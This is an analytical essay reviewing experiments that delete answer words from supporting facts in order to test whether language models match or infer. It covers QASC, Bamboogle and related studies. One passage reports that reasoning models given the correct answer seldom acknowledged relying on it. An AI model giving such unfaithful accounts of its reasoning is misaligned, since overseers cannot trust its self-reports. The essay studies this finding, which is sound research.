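Having the facts raised Flan-T5's score by 18 points, from 79% to 97%, and deleting the key from them removed 14 of those points. After the deletion, LLaMA 2 7B scored 40%, slightly below its 43% without facts. LLaMA 2 13B still scored 75%, well above its 55% without facts, so the edited facts still seem to have helped it considerably. But the comparison is not quite fair for the LLaMA models, because the demonstrations included deductions in the deletion prompts and not in the no-facts prompt. Part of the 13B model's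 20-point gap may therefore come from the deductions. Mehrafarin and colleagues did not test a prompt with deductions in the demonstrations but no facts for the test question, which would have separated the two effects.

### How many items did the deletion change?

Mehrafarin and colleagues say that one of the facts contains the correct choice "in most cases", but they give no rate. Without it, we can't tell how much accuracy fell on the items that deletion changed, because the accuracy after deletion is averaged over all items, including those whose facts never contained the correct choice. If the facts contained it in 80% of items, a 15-point drop overall would mean a drop of about 19 points on the changed items. At 60%, it would mean a drop of 25 points.

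The researchers also don't fully specify how they matched answers to the text. They describe removing the answer as a "sequence" from the fact, and their example answers, "matter" and "climate", are single words. If they deleted only exact matches of the whole answer, they would have missed some leaky items, such as the caverns item, whose answer is split between the two facts. The drop would then understate the effect of a more thorough deletion.

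Both gaps would be easy to fill. Counting the items that the deletion changed, and scoring the changed and unchanged items separately, would show how large the effect is on items that contained answer words. The unchanged items would also serve as a check, since accuracy on them should stay about the same.

### How precise are the scores?

Mehrafarin and colleagues used QASC's 926 development items because the public test items come without their gold facts. They give no error margins, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for estimating them. For a score *p* (as a proportion) on *n* independent items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 75% on 926 items, this is 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, is 75% ± 2.8 points.

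The standard error of a difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This gives LLaMA 2 13B's 15-point drop a margin of about 3.4 points.

This treats the 926 items as independent, which they are not. Khot and colleagues built the development items from only 103 seed facts, about nine items to each, and a model that misunderstands a seed fact may get several of its items wrong. In the worst case, all the items from one seed fact would be right or wrong together, and the 926 items would tell us no more than 103 independent ones. The margins would then be about three times as wide:

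| Model | Drop after deleting the key | Margin if items are independent | Margin in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 15 points | ±3.4 | ±10.2 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 34 points | ±4.2 | ±12.7 |
| Flan-T5 | 14 points | ±2.7 | ±8.0 |

The true margins probably lie between these columns. When Miller allowed for related questions in three other benchmarks, the standard errors grew by factors of 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1. Comparing the two prompts item by item would probably narrow the margins, because the same questions tend to be hard under both, but this requires the individual answers. Even in the worst case, all three drops are larger than their margins, so they are not plausibly due to chance in the selection of items.

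Several smaller differences are much less certain. LLaMA 2 13B's 2-point loss from deleting the words the facts share is within the margin of error even if the items are independent. The gap between LLaMA 2 7B's 40% after the key's deletion and its 43% without facts is also within the margin. LLaMA 2 7B loses 5 points more from deleting the key than from deleting the words shared by the question and fact 1. The margin for that difference is 4.5 points if the items are independent, and a modest correlation between them would widen it past 5.

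These margins also leave out how the scores might change with other worked examples, since every result depends on the same three. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, and the researchers ran each experiment with a single random seed, after finding no inconsistencies between seeds in earlier runs.

### What one fact was enough for

When prompts included only one fact, LLaMA 2 13B gained 16 points from fact 1 and only 5 from fact 2, compared with having no facts. Flan-T5 gained about the same from either. Mehrafarin and colleagues describe fact 1 as generally closer to the question and fact 2 as containing the answer. If so, a model that picks whichever option appears in the text should benefit mainly from fact 2.

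One explanation is that LLaMA 2 13B, when it had to answer directly, did not choose options simply because they appeared in the text. Another is that the key is often in fact 1, as in the climate and transplanted-organ items. Comparing scores for each single-fact prompt, grouped by which fact contains the key, could distinguish these explanations. Without those scores, the result is a reason to be careful about how much of LLaMA's accuracy to attribute to matching.

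Mehrafarin and colleagues argue that a model cannot carry out the two-step inference without both facts, and ask what else it could be using from one of them. High accuracy with one fact could come from matching, but also from ordinary one-step reading or from an inference that uses a remembered fact. When Khot and colleagues examined 50 questions from the finished benchmark, they found 7 that could be answered from one fact and another 4 that did not use either. The climate question seems to need only one fact, since anyone who knows that moisture is water in the air can answer it from fact 1. A model may also already know the missing fact. If it is told only that uneven heating of air produces wind, it can remember that people use wind to make electricity and complete the inference.

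### Shuffling the words

In another test, the researchers shuffled the words of each fact at random. Fact 1 of the climate item became "generally described is temperature in terms of climate moisture and". Shuffling should seriously impair a model that uses what the facts state, because word order determines a sentence's meaning, but it should hardly affect a model that matches words from the options, since all the words are still there.

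Shuffling the words in the facts had little effect on accuracy on QASC. Shuffled facts are at least as ungrammatical as facts with a missing word, so broken grammar alone does not seem to explain why deleting the key lowered accuracy.

Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether the models were putting the shuffled words back in order before answering. They gave the models three examples of shuffled sentences with their originals and asked them to restore others. LLaMA 2 restored 10% of the sentences and Flan-T5 restored 21%, mostly short ones such as "a stopwatch is used to measure time". The researchers conclude that the models could not restore the order of more complex sentences, so restoration cannot explain their accuracy.

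That conclusion goes a little too far, because readers can often recover a sentence's meaning without reproducing its wording. Given "wind electricity for used producing is", most people would guess the right relation, since electricity does not produce wind. A model might also put "moisture and temperature" where the original had "temperature and moisture", which doesn't change the meaning. The shuffling test would be more telling with facts whose words can be arranged into two opposite, equally believable statements, such as which of two animals eats the other, but school science facts seldom allow that.

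### Bamboogle: the same tests without options

All the QASC results depend on answer options and on questions whose answers the models may already know. To avoid both problems, Mehrafarin and colleagues repeated most of the tests on Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions that a popular search engine could not answer correctly. They used Wikipedia to break each question into two facts and dropped the questions whose facts they could not find there, which left 112 of 125. One question asks who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded. Its facts are "Citibank was founded in 1812" and "The President of the United States in 1812 was James Madison".

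The model now had to write the answer itself, so the researchers could no longer score it by checking a letter. They used ROUGE-1 instead, which measures how many single words an answer shares with the reference answer. They chose it because models rearranged dates, writing "30 April 1789" for "April 30, 1789", or gave only part of them. But ROUGE-1 also gives credit to wrong answers that share words with the reference. "James Monroe" would earn about half the credit when the correct answer is "James Madison". The Bamboogle scores are therefore not percentages of correct answers and can't be compared directly with the QASC scores.

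| Prompt | LLaMA 2 13B | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts, with deduction | 74 | 96 |
| Both facts, no deduction | 56 | 94 |
| Fact 1 only | 28 | 37 |
| Fact 2 only | 10 | 95 |
| No facts | 6 | 22 |
| No facts, "think step by step" | 11 | 6 |
| Both facts with deduction, words shuffled | 63 | 77 |
| Without words fact 1 shares with the question | 62 | 96 |
| Without words fact 2 shares with the question | 71 | 92 |
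| Without words the two facts share | 70 | 84 |

Models score low on Bamboogle without the facts, which makes it a better test of what they take from the context. Mehrafarin and colleagues did not delete the answers from Bamboogle. Its questions have no answer options, so deleting "James Madison" would leave the name nowhere in the prompt. Bamboogle can show how models extract an answer from a text, but it can't serve as a second test of answer-option leakage.

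The most revealing result in the table is Flan-T5's score of 95 with fact 2 alone, almost the same as with both facts. The sentence about the president in 1812 doesn't include the year Citibank was founded. But the answer must be a president, and the text names only one, so a model can pick that name. This is the open-answer counterpart of a leaky multiple-choice item, since the text contains only one candidate of the right kind.

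LLaMA 2 13B scored only 10 with the same information, and the researchers do not explain why. As on QASC, it did better with fact 1 alone. A model that learned in training who was president in 1812 can answer from Citibank's founding date alone, so prior knowledge may account for some of the 28.

Deleting linking words, the words a fact shares with the question, is a weak test on questions like these. It shrinks the fact about Madison to "1812 James Madison", which breaks the sentence but leaves little except the answer. Unsurprisingly, Flan-T5 still scored 92 on average after this deletion.

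Mehrafarin and colleagues again describe the effect of shuffling as minimal, though the scores fell by 11 points for LLaMA 2 13B and 19 for Flan-T5. With 112 questions, the margin on LLaMA's drop is about 12 points by the same formula, so it could be chance. The margin on Flan-T5's drop is about 9, so word order probably did matter to it on this set. (Miller notes that the formula tends to give margins that are too wide for scores with partial credit, so LLaMA's drop may be real as well.)

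### Scrambled names and dates

A model asked "when" can look for a date, and a model asked "who" can look for a name. To make this harder, the researchers scrambled the letters of names that were answers, put them in lower case, and turned dates into nonsense words. David Dinkins, the first African American mayor of New York City, became "ddaiv nkisdni". The scrambling covered 96% of the questions. The same models then scored:

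| Facts in the prompt | LLaMA 2 13B | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers, normal word order | 74 | 96 |
| Original answers, shuffled words | 63 | 77 |
| Scrambled answers, normal word order | 49 | 97 |
| Scrambled answers, shuffled words | 10 | 59 |

LLaMA 2 13B lost 25 points when the answers stopped looking like names and dates, while Flan-T5 lost nothing. When the words were also shuffled, both lost another 38 or 39 points. In a footnote, Mehrafarin and colleagues warn that Flan-T5's score of 59 is probably too high, because ROUGE-1 is less strict than exact match and the answers looked worse when they read them.

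They take LLaMA's drop in score as a sign that it relied on recognising names and dates, and Flan-T5's steady score as possible evidence of real transitive reasoning. The second interpretation is hard to accept because Flan-T5 had scored 95 on the original questions with fact 2 alone, so it could find the answer without the other fact. It may have done the same here by copying whatever followed "The first African American mayor of New York City was". Testing the scrambled questions with only fact 2 would have settled this, but the study did not do so.

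LLaMA's loss has another possible explanation. "ddaiv nkisdni" is harder to copy accurately than a familiar name, and a model might correct it to "David Dinkins". That answer would be right but would score zero because it shares no word with the scrambled reference.

### What Flan-T5 had learned from QASC

Flan-T5's QASC scores are especially hard to interpret because of its training data. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes that data as a mixture of 1,836 tasks, including every dataset in a public collection of prompts. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, which documents those prompts, includes a sample QASC item, the one about clouds and beads of water. Mehrafarin and colleagues used the same item as a demonstration, so Flan-T5 had probably already trained on it.

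One of the collection's QASC prompts gives the two facts and the question but no options, and the model has to write out the correct answer. A model can often do well at this by learning which phrase to copy from the facts. Training rewards both copying and inference when they lead to the same answer, so we can't tell from Flan-T5's scores of 97% to 99% on intact facts which one it learned.

Flan-T5 had probably not memorised the items it was tested on. Mehrafarin and colleagues used the development items to avoid questions from its training, and Khot and colleagues had kept all questions from the same or similar seed facts in the same part of the benchmark. But Flan-T5 had been trained on other questions with the same format and subject, which may be why it scored 79% without any facts.

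### The researchers' conclusions and limits

Mehrafarin and colleagues state their main conclusion more cautiously when they report the deletions than in their discussion. They first write that, for certain questions, the models may find a matching sequence among the options and use it to answer. In the discussion, they write that the models "primarily rely on spotting answer keywords rather than true reasoning". The QASC scores fit the cautious version better. LLaMA 2 13B still answered three quarters of the questions correctly after the answer words were deleted from the facts. The researchers point to prior knowledge as a source of correct answers, but the same model scored just 55% when it had only that knowledge to rely on.

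They also conclude that models not trained on this kind of reasoning do better when the demonstrations include deductions, and the LLaMA scores on both benchmarks support this. They advise against taking performance on reasoning benchmarks at face value. Even on a cautious reading of the results, that advice is sound, because a double-digit loss from deleting a few words is large enough to change how models compare.

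The researchers acknowledge substantial limits. Both benchmarks involve a single form of deduction, two "if A then B" steps in a row, so the results may not extend to other forms, such as reasoning from the absence of an effect to the absence of its cause. The experiments measure the models' answers but don't explain them. Explaining them would require control over the models and their training data. The researchers hypothesize that Flan-T5 learned transitive reasoning from its training, but they leave this question to future work. Testing it would require two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training included datasets involving such reasoning.

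## Do other deletion and masking experiments find the same?

In other experiments, models also usually do worse when researchers remove or hide words that point to the answer. But these experiments remove different words from different parts of the prompt, so they don't directly confirm the QASC result. Mehrafarin and colleagues deleted the answer words from the gold facts of multiple-choice items, but they tested models from 2022 and 2023. A search for newer tests found no others that did this.

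### Removing words from the passage

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) ran an early set of such tests on ten reading benchmarks in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*. They altered the questions or passages in twelve ways, each removing something a reader would need for one skill. For example, deleting function words such as "the", "of" and "not" removes much of the grammar. If a model can still answer a question after the change, the question doesn't require that skill.

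The model was the large version of BERT, which the researchers trained on each benchmark's original questions. Five of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. Guessing would score 50% on MultiRC and 25% on the others:

| Passage | ARC | MCTest | MultiRC | RACE | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 52.7% | 87.8% | 78.0% | 68.8% | 85.4% |
| Function words deleted | 48.0% | 80.3% | 74.5% | 62.0% | 82.6% |
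| All words shuffled | 47.4% | 47.2% | 64.3% | 51.7% | 78.6% |
| Content words deleted | 44.0% | 32.2% | 61.9% | 43.2% | 68.9% |
| No passage | 40.3% | 32.5% | 61.7% | 41.0% | 71.7% |

Deleting the content words (everything except the function words) left BERT within 4 points of its no-context baseline on all five benchmarks. So nearly everything BERT gained from the passages came from content words. A model that matches strings would show this result, but so would one that understands the passage, because content words carry most of the meaning. Mehrafarin and colleagues ran a much narrower test, deleting only the key's words.

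The effect of shuffling was small on QASC but not on every benchmark in the table. Shuffling lowered BERT's score by 5 points on ARC, whose school-science questions resemble QASC's, and by 41 points on MCTest. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that MCTest's limited vocabulary makes its questions depend more on the context, while ARC's factual texts matter less.

Some of these losses occurred because the altered text was unfamiliar to the models. When the researchers retrained BERT on shuffled passages, its average score across the ten benchmarks rose from 62% to 80% of the original. The models in the QASC experiment were not trained on damaged facts either, so unfamiliar input may explain part of their drops.

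In another test, Sugawara and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech and a number, so "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" became "noun27 noun28 noun29". A repeated word kept its number, so a model could still match words but had no access to their meanings. This is roughly the reverse of answer-word deletion, which removes the match and leaves most of the meaning. On SQuAD v1.1, where the answer is a phrase in the passage and scores give partial credit for overlapping words, BERT retrained on the altered text scored 61.2, compared with 91.5 on the original. On the multiple-choice benchmarks other than MultiRC, its accuracy fell to between 25% and 29%, close to chance.

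The researchers attribute this to the options sharing too few words with the passage for a model to find the right one. If so, a model that relied on matching alone would not do well on these four benchmarks. QASC with its gold facts might give a very different result, but it was not among the ten tested.

A model can also answer correctly from a shuffled passage when the key's wording doesn't appear in it. One RACE question asks what we can learn about Chris Ulmer, a teacher, and the key is "He praises his students one by one". The passage describes Ulmer calling up students individually to express admiration, but contains neither "praises" nor "one by one". It also contains "Syona's" and "video", which point to two of the distractors. BERT still chose the key after the researchers shuffled the passage. In a sample of 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly, it got 75% right with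 shuffled passages, although the researchers judged that a person could solve only 30%.

### Recent models can often do without the passage

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted words from the evidence for 1,519 biomedical yes/no questions from the BioASQ benchmark. The evidence was gold snippets, short passages that experts chose for each question, so the experiment is closer than most recent work to deleting words from gold facts. However, the only options are "yes" and "no", so the correct option has no distinctive words that could appear in the snippets.

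The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no. Chance is 50%. When the researchers deleted every noun from the snippets, five models kept 88% to 98% of their above-chance score. With no snippets, the models kept 64% to 89%, most likely because they had already learned the biology in training.

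Majmudar (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, found a similar result with puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. Majmudar deleted an example that contained information needed for at least one question. The models rarely declined to answer, although their instructions allowed it, and their answers were often still correct. They may have learned the language or memorized the puzzle during training, or inferred the missing rule.

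If deleting the answer words from QASC's supporting facts lowered a recent model's accuracy only slightly, that would be weak evidence that the model had been reasoning from those facts, because it might have learned the science in training.

### Removing words from the options

In *PARADISE*, Uzunoğlu, Safa and Şahin (2024) deleted shared words from the options instead. Their benchmark uses tutorials from wikiHow, a how-to website. Each question is a tutorial's goal, such as "Stop Eating Fast Food", and the model must pick the tip or warning that belongs to it from four options. There is no supporting text, so any matching is between the question and the options.

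The researchers worried that an item becomes trivial if only one option shares a keyword with the goal. They deleted such keywords from the correct option and the distractors, which removed about two tokens from options that average about 40. Accuracy fell by 15% to 20% for four BERT-style models trained on the task, and by 5% to 15% for five large language models, including GPT-4, that received only instructions.

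An appendix compares deletion with three kinds of replacement, using only the trained models. The table shows what happened to part of the key and part of a distractor for the fast-food goal, with the approximate loss of accuracy over all items:

| Change to the shared words | Key | Distractor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "a fast food addiction" | "your eating disorder" | – |
| Replaced by a synonym | "a flying food addiction" | "your eat disorder" | 10% |
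| Deleted | "a addiction" | "your disorder" | 15–20% |
| Replaced by the word "placeholder" | "a placeholder placeholder addiction" | "your placeholder disorder" | 15–20% |
| Replaced by BERT's guess | "a new drug addiction" | "your anxiety disorder" | 15–20% |

These changes often remove the reason the key is correct. A tip about beating a drug addiction is no longer an obvious answer to a question about fast food, even for a careful reader. The problem is worse because Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose distractors that resembled the key. When the goal is to prepare for a long car trip, all four options recommend drinking water, so a reader has to rely on the few words that connect one of them to travel.

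Synonyms did the least damage, which might mean that the models relied partly on meaning. But the synonym program left "food" in the fast-food key, so half of the literal match remained. It also replaced "fast" with "flying", a synonym only in some contexts. A fairer test would replace every shared word with a good synonym and check that people can still answer.

The QASC deletion avoids part of this problem because it leaves the options unchanged. In PARADISE, the deletion changes the statements the model must choose between, so the resulting drop is weaker evidence about matching.

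### Hiding the answer in a chain of reasoning

In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues varied how openly a prompt gave away the answer. They used 158 Chinese problems from RoR-Bench, a benchmark of familiar puzzles edited so that the well-known solution no longer works. The models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options.

The most helpful prompt gave the model the problem and its correct answer. The second instead gave the problem and a chain of reasoning that included the answer, written by a model that had been told it. In the third, GPT-4o had replaced every mention of the answer in the chain with a placeholder. The fourth left out any sentence from the chain that stated or clearly revealed the answer, and the last contained only the problem.

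Wu and colleagues tested ten reasoning models, but only five of them showed their reasoning and could take part in all five conditions: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two versions of Grok 3 Mini. The averages were:

| Added to the problem | Five models | All ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 89.5% | 84.8% |
| Reasoning that includes the answer | 77.0% | – |
| Same reasoning, answer masked | 57.8% | – |
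| Same reasoning, revealing sentences removed | 46.5% | – |
| Nothing | 28.6% | 28.2% |

Masking the answer lowered the five models' scores by 19 points on average. The drops ranged from 11 points for each version of Grok 3 Mini to 29 for DeepSeek-R1. With only 158 problems, the margin of error on one model's drop is about 10 points, so the Grok results alone would be weak evidence.

The paper's abstract gives a larger drop, 26.9 points, but that figure compares all ten models given the answer with the five given the masked chain. For the same five models, the gap is 31.6 points. In both comparisons, the masked-chain prompt adds reasoning as well as removing the answer, so the 19-point drop is a better measure of the effect of masking.

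Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' memory is anchored to final answers more than to patterns of reasoning. It isn't clear that the experiment tests memory, because any sensible reader would do better when shown the answer. The reasoning also helped on its own. Adding the reasoning chain to the problem with the answer masked doubled accuracy, from 28.6% to 57.8%.

Another test varied whether the answer and the reasoning were correct, taking the wrong versions from the original puzzle's solution. The five models averaged 56.6% with a correct answer and wrong reasoning, 41.4% with a wrong answer and correct reasoning, and 8.1% when both were wrong. They evidently used both the answer and the reasoning, and on average the answer had more influence. For the two versions of Grok 3 Mini, the first two scores differed by less than 8 points.

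When the prompt included the correct answer, the models said that they knew or were using it in only 19.75% of responses on average, from 7% for QwQ-32B to 40% for one version of Grok 3 Mini. Having the answer raised average accuracy by 56.6 percentage points, so on at least 37% of problems a model got the right answer only when it was supplied and did not mention having it. A model's own account of how it reached an answer is therefore a poor check for matching.

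Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, found a similar gap with single words. They removed one word at a time from a model's context, kept the cases where this changed the model's next word, and asked the same model whether the removal would make a difference. Two Qwen-3.5 models wrongly answered no in 31% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and two Gemma-3 models in 11% to 46%. Predicting its own next word is harder for a model than reporting that it read an answer, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

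Masking hides less in a multiple-choice item than in RoR-Bench, because the key is still among the options. A model can try each option in the gap to see which fits. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a similar effect when they masked a word in one of two paired sentences and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. On MNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, the model restored 56% of the masked words when the word was allowed to appear in the other sentence and 29% when it was not. The researchers attribute most of the difference to copying. After an answer-word deletion on QASC, a model might likewise use the options to restore the missing words in the fact, and the drop in accuracy would understate how much the model needs the key's words.

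### How the results compare

The experiments agree that removing such words usually lowers accuracy, but the sizes of the drops don't measure the same thing:

| Study | Words removed or hidden | Where | Models | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | The key | Gold facts | LLaMA 2 13B, LLaMA 2 7B, Flan-T5 | 15, 34 and 14 points |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Words shared with the question | Options | Four trained BERT-style models | 15–20% |
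| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Words shared with the question | Options | Five large language models | 5–15% |
| Wu and colleagues | The answer | Chain of reasoning | Five reasoning models | 19 points on average |
| Sugawara and colleagues | All content words | Passage | BERT-large | 9–56 points on multiple-choice benchmarks |
| Talman and Chatzikyriakidis | All nouns | Gold snippets | Five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2–12% of above-chance AUC |

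Only the first row concerns answer-option leakage. The similar figures for QASC, PARADISE and the masked chains are probably a coincidence, because the tasks differ so much.

Removing a word that any solver would need can also cause a large drop in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues blocked a model's direct access to the most influential word in each prompt. On a benchmark of arithmetic word problems, this reduced Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy from 72.3% to 44.2% and Gemma-3-12B's from 86.5% to 67.9%. The researchers think the word was often a number in the calculation.

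Deleting text shortens the prompt and moves the remaining words, which might itself disturb a model, but this worry seems less serious. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) compares deletion with a method that hides the same text while leaving everything else in its original position. The two methods gave scores within 1.5 points of each other for two Qwen3 models answering questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining documents. The test removed whole sections, so it doesn't rule out a problem with the broken grammar that single-word deletions leave.

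### Do larger models depend less on the matched words?

Larger or more accurate models often lose less accuracy, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they rely less on matching answer words. On QASC, LLaMA 2 7B lost more than the 13B version when the key was deleted, but it also lost more from every other deletion. The 7B model lost only 5 to 9 points more from deleting the key than from deleting linking words, compared with 10 to 13 points for the 13B model. By that measure, the larger model depended at least as much on the answer words.

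In PARADISE, the large language models lost less accuracy than the much smaller BERT-style models when the keywords were deleted. But the smaller models had trained on tens of thousands of items with the keywords in place, so they may have learned that shared words are a good clue. Some of the large models also had less accuracy to lose. Before the deletion, Vicuna 33B scored 53% on warnings, while DistilBERT, the weakest of the trained models, scored 82%. Since chance is 25%, a 10-point drop would remove over a third of Vicuna's above-chance accuracy and about a sixth of DistilBERT's.

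Among the trained models, DistilBERT lost the most and DeBERTa, the most accurate, lost the least. All four were trained on the same items, so this is better evidence that a stronger model can rely less on shared words. The stronger model may also be better at guessing what the damaged options meant.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis allow for different starting points by calculating the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

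R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (original score − chance)

On QASC, where chance is 12.5%, R is 81 for LLaMA 2 13B, 45 for LLaMA 2 7B and 83 for Flan-T5. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the measure on items that give two sentences and ask whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or neither. They deleted all the nouns from both sentences. Their comparison of OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3 32B is especially useful because the two models had the same training data:

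| Benchmark | R for OLMo 3 7B | R for OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 68 | 70 |
| ANLI | 14 | 19 |

The choice of benchmark mattered far more than a fourfold increase in model size. For every system that answered directly, the share of performance kept on MNLI was at least 1.5 times the share kept on ANLI. People wrote ANLI's items to fool strong models, which left fewer superficial cues, whereas the wording of the second sentence in MNLI often reveals the answer. Memorisation is unlikely to be the main reason, since the same pattern appeared on 316 new items that the researchers had models write either in MNLI's style or without its best-known cues.

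Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasoned before answering, had an R of 43 on MNLI and 38 on ANLI. Reasoning may have made it less dependent on MNLI's cues, but this is only one model, tested on 400 items per task. The researchers also corrected most of the other models' scores, but not Grok's, for a tendency to repeat one answer when the text is damaged. This repetition can exaggerate the loss of information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items without nouns, and the correction raised its R from 22 to 49.

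On the biomedical questions, deleting nouns from the snippets lowered the larger OLMo model's above-chance score by 6% and the smaller model's by 12%. Most of this apparent advantage of size came from prior knowledge. With no snippets, the larger model kept 77% of its above-chance score and the smaller one kept 64%. Measured against only the part of the score that depended on the snippets, the losses from deleting nouns were about 26% and 33%.

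The NoLiMa results suggest that large models also depend less on a match for lookup. None of these experiments used leaked items to measure the separate question of whether large models are less inclined to choose an option because it appears in the text. OLMo 3 7B and 32B would be good models for such a test, provided the researchers also measured their accuracy without the facts.

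## Does the drop show that models match instead of infer?

The drop alone doesn't show that models match instead of infer, because a model that infers needs the deleted words too. In a chain of the form "A leads to B, B leads to C", C is both the string a model could match and the conclusion it would have to infer, so deleting C removes the evidence for the inference as well as the cue for matching.

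After the deletion, the second fact in the made-up item about tovels reads only "Marn is used for making". A matcher can no longer find "quib", but a perfect reasoner can't reach the answer either, because nothing now connects marn with any of the four options. Both fall from 100% to the 25% expected from guessing, so the drop can't show whether a model was matching or inferring.

A reasoner does somewhat better with real words, because anyone who knows a little about wind can still tell that "Wind is used for producing" fits "electricity production" better than "erosion prevention". How much a reasoner's accuracy drops therefore depends on how much it already knows about the subject.

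A model that answered purely from memory would lose nothing when the facts changed. Mehrafarin and colleagues found losses of 14 to 34 points, so their models were using the facts. We still don't know whether the models inferred the answers from the facts or matched the answer options to words in them.

Deletion also leaves broken sentences, such as the climate fact that begins "is generally described". *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues that in any deletion test without retraining, a drop may come from the missing information or from inputs that look unlike anything in the training data. To separate these causes, it proposes making the same deletions in the training data and retraining the model before testing it.

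On QASC that remedy would create a new problem. The gap in the fact is always where the key stood, so a retrained model could learn to choose whichever option fits the gap. It would be simpler to replace the key with a vague phrase that keeps the sentence grammatical, as in "Wind is used for producing many things", though this still removes the evidence along with the cue.

### How much of the facts' value went with the key?

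A 15-point drop means more if the facts had added 20 points than if they had added 60. We can therefore express the loss as a share of what the facts had contributed:

share lost = (score with intact facts − score after deletion) / (score with intact facts − score without facts)

| | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 2 7B | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points that the facts added | 35 | 31 | 18 |
| Points lost when the key was deleted | 15 | 34 | 14 |
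| Share lost | 43% (±9) | 110% (±15) | 78% (±18) |

The margins are 95% intervals and treat the 926 items as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

Unlike the raw drop, the share doesn't depend on how many items contained the key in their facts, which Mehrafarin and colleagues did not report. A pure matcher benefits from the facts only where the key appears in them, and the deletion changes exactly those items, so the matcher should lose its whole gain whether the key appears in 60% of items or 90%. LLaMA 2 13B lost less than half of its gain. Some of what it kept could come from fragments that the deletion missed, such as a key split between the two facts, but pure matching describes this model poorly.

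LLaMA 2 7B lost everything it had gained, but this doesn't show that it was matching. The loss is equally consistent with a model that infers but knows too little science to fill the gap.

These shares are rough because the demonstrations in the no-facts prompt had no deductions, so the gain from the facts includes whatever the LLaMA models gained from writing deductions. With the gain from the runs without deductions (22, 13 and 20 points), the shares become 68%, 262% and 70%. A model can't lose 262% of a gain, so this is clearly the wrong denominator for the 7B model's loss. For the 13B model, the share is well below 100% either way.

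The loss also includes the damage that any deletion does. LLaMA 2 7B lost 5 to 9 points more than it did when linking words were deleted. If we count only those points, its share falls from 110% to between 16% and 29%. The same subtraction leaves 29% to 37% for the 13B model and 39% to 67% for Flan-T5.

These aren't simply the corrected figures, because removing the linking words also removes evidence. A model that infers needs those words to connect the marn in one fact to the marn in the other, so its score should drop without them, apart from any effect on grammar. By that logic, LLaMA 2 13B seems to match instead of infer, since its score hardly dropped.

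A reader can restore a missing link much more easily than a missing answer. Suppose the facts are "produce marn" and "Marn is used for making quib", and the question is what tovels can help to make. A reader would probably answer "quib", assuming that tovels produce marn because the facts are presumably there for a reason. So a model could do well without the links and badly without the answer even if it infers rather than matches.

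### What the single facts contributed

The runs with one fact provide evidence that doesn't involve deletion. If a model only matched, its gain from each fact should be roughly proportional to how often that fact contains the key. LLaMA 2 13B gained about three times as much from fact 1 as from fact 2, so fact 1 would have to contain the key about three times as often, but Mehrafarin and colleagues describe the reverse.

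We can also ask whether the two facts were worth more together than apart. An inference from A to C needs both, so a reasoner that lacks background knowledge should gain little from either fact alone and a lot from the pair. These are the gains over having no facts, in the runs without deductions:

| | Fact 1 alone | Fact 2 alone | Sum of the two | Both facts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 16 | 5 | 21 | 22 |
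| LLaMA 2 7B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Flan-T5 | 15 | 16 | 31 | 20 |

For the 13B model, the gain from having both facts almost exactly equaled the sum of the gains from each fact alone. This is expected if each fact helps separately, whether through matching, one-step reading or a fact the model remembers. (Flan-T5's sum is not informative, because adding 31 points to its 79% would take it past 100%.) Only the 7B model gained clearly more from the pair than from the two facts separately, by 9 points with a margin of about 6. Its deletion result looks the most like matching, but it seems to have needed both facts, so its large drop is weak evidence of matching. It still reasoned poorly, getting only 56% right with both facts.

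### Separating the evidence from the wording

A better experiment would vary the evidence and the key's wording independently. That gives four versions of each item. Suppose the first fact is always "Tovels produce marn", the question is still what tovels can help to make, and the options are honey, glue, paint and rope. The second fact then changes as follows:

| | "Honey" appears | "Honey" does not appear |
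|---|---|---|
| The facts support honey | Marn is used for making honey. | Marn is used for making the sweet food that bees store. |
| The facts do not support honey | Marn is sold in the same shops as honey. | Marn is sold in small shops. |

All four sentences are grammatical, so ungrammatical text can't explain a difference. Tovels don't exist, so no model can have learned the answer in training. Some models would have learned the answers to real science questions, and the design can measure that too.

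The next table gives the scores that different kinds of model would get. The numbers are invented and assume four options, so that guessing scores 25%:

| Invented model | Evidence and wording | Evidence only | Wording only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always matches, otherwise guesses | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Always infers, otherwise guesses | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Knows 60% of answers, ignores the facts | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
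| Knows 40%, infers on 30%, matches on 30% | 100% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 55% |

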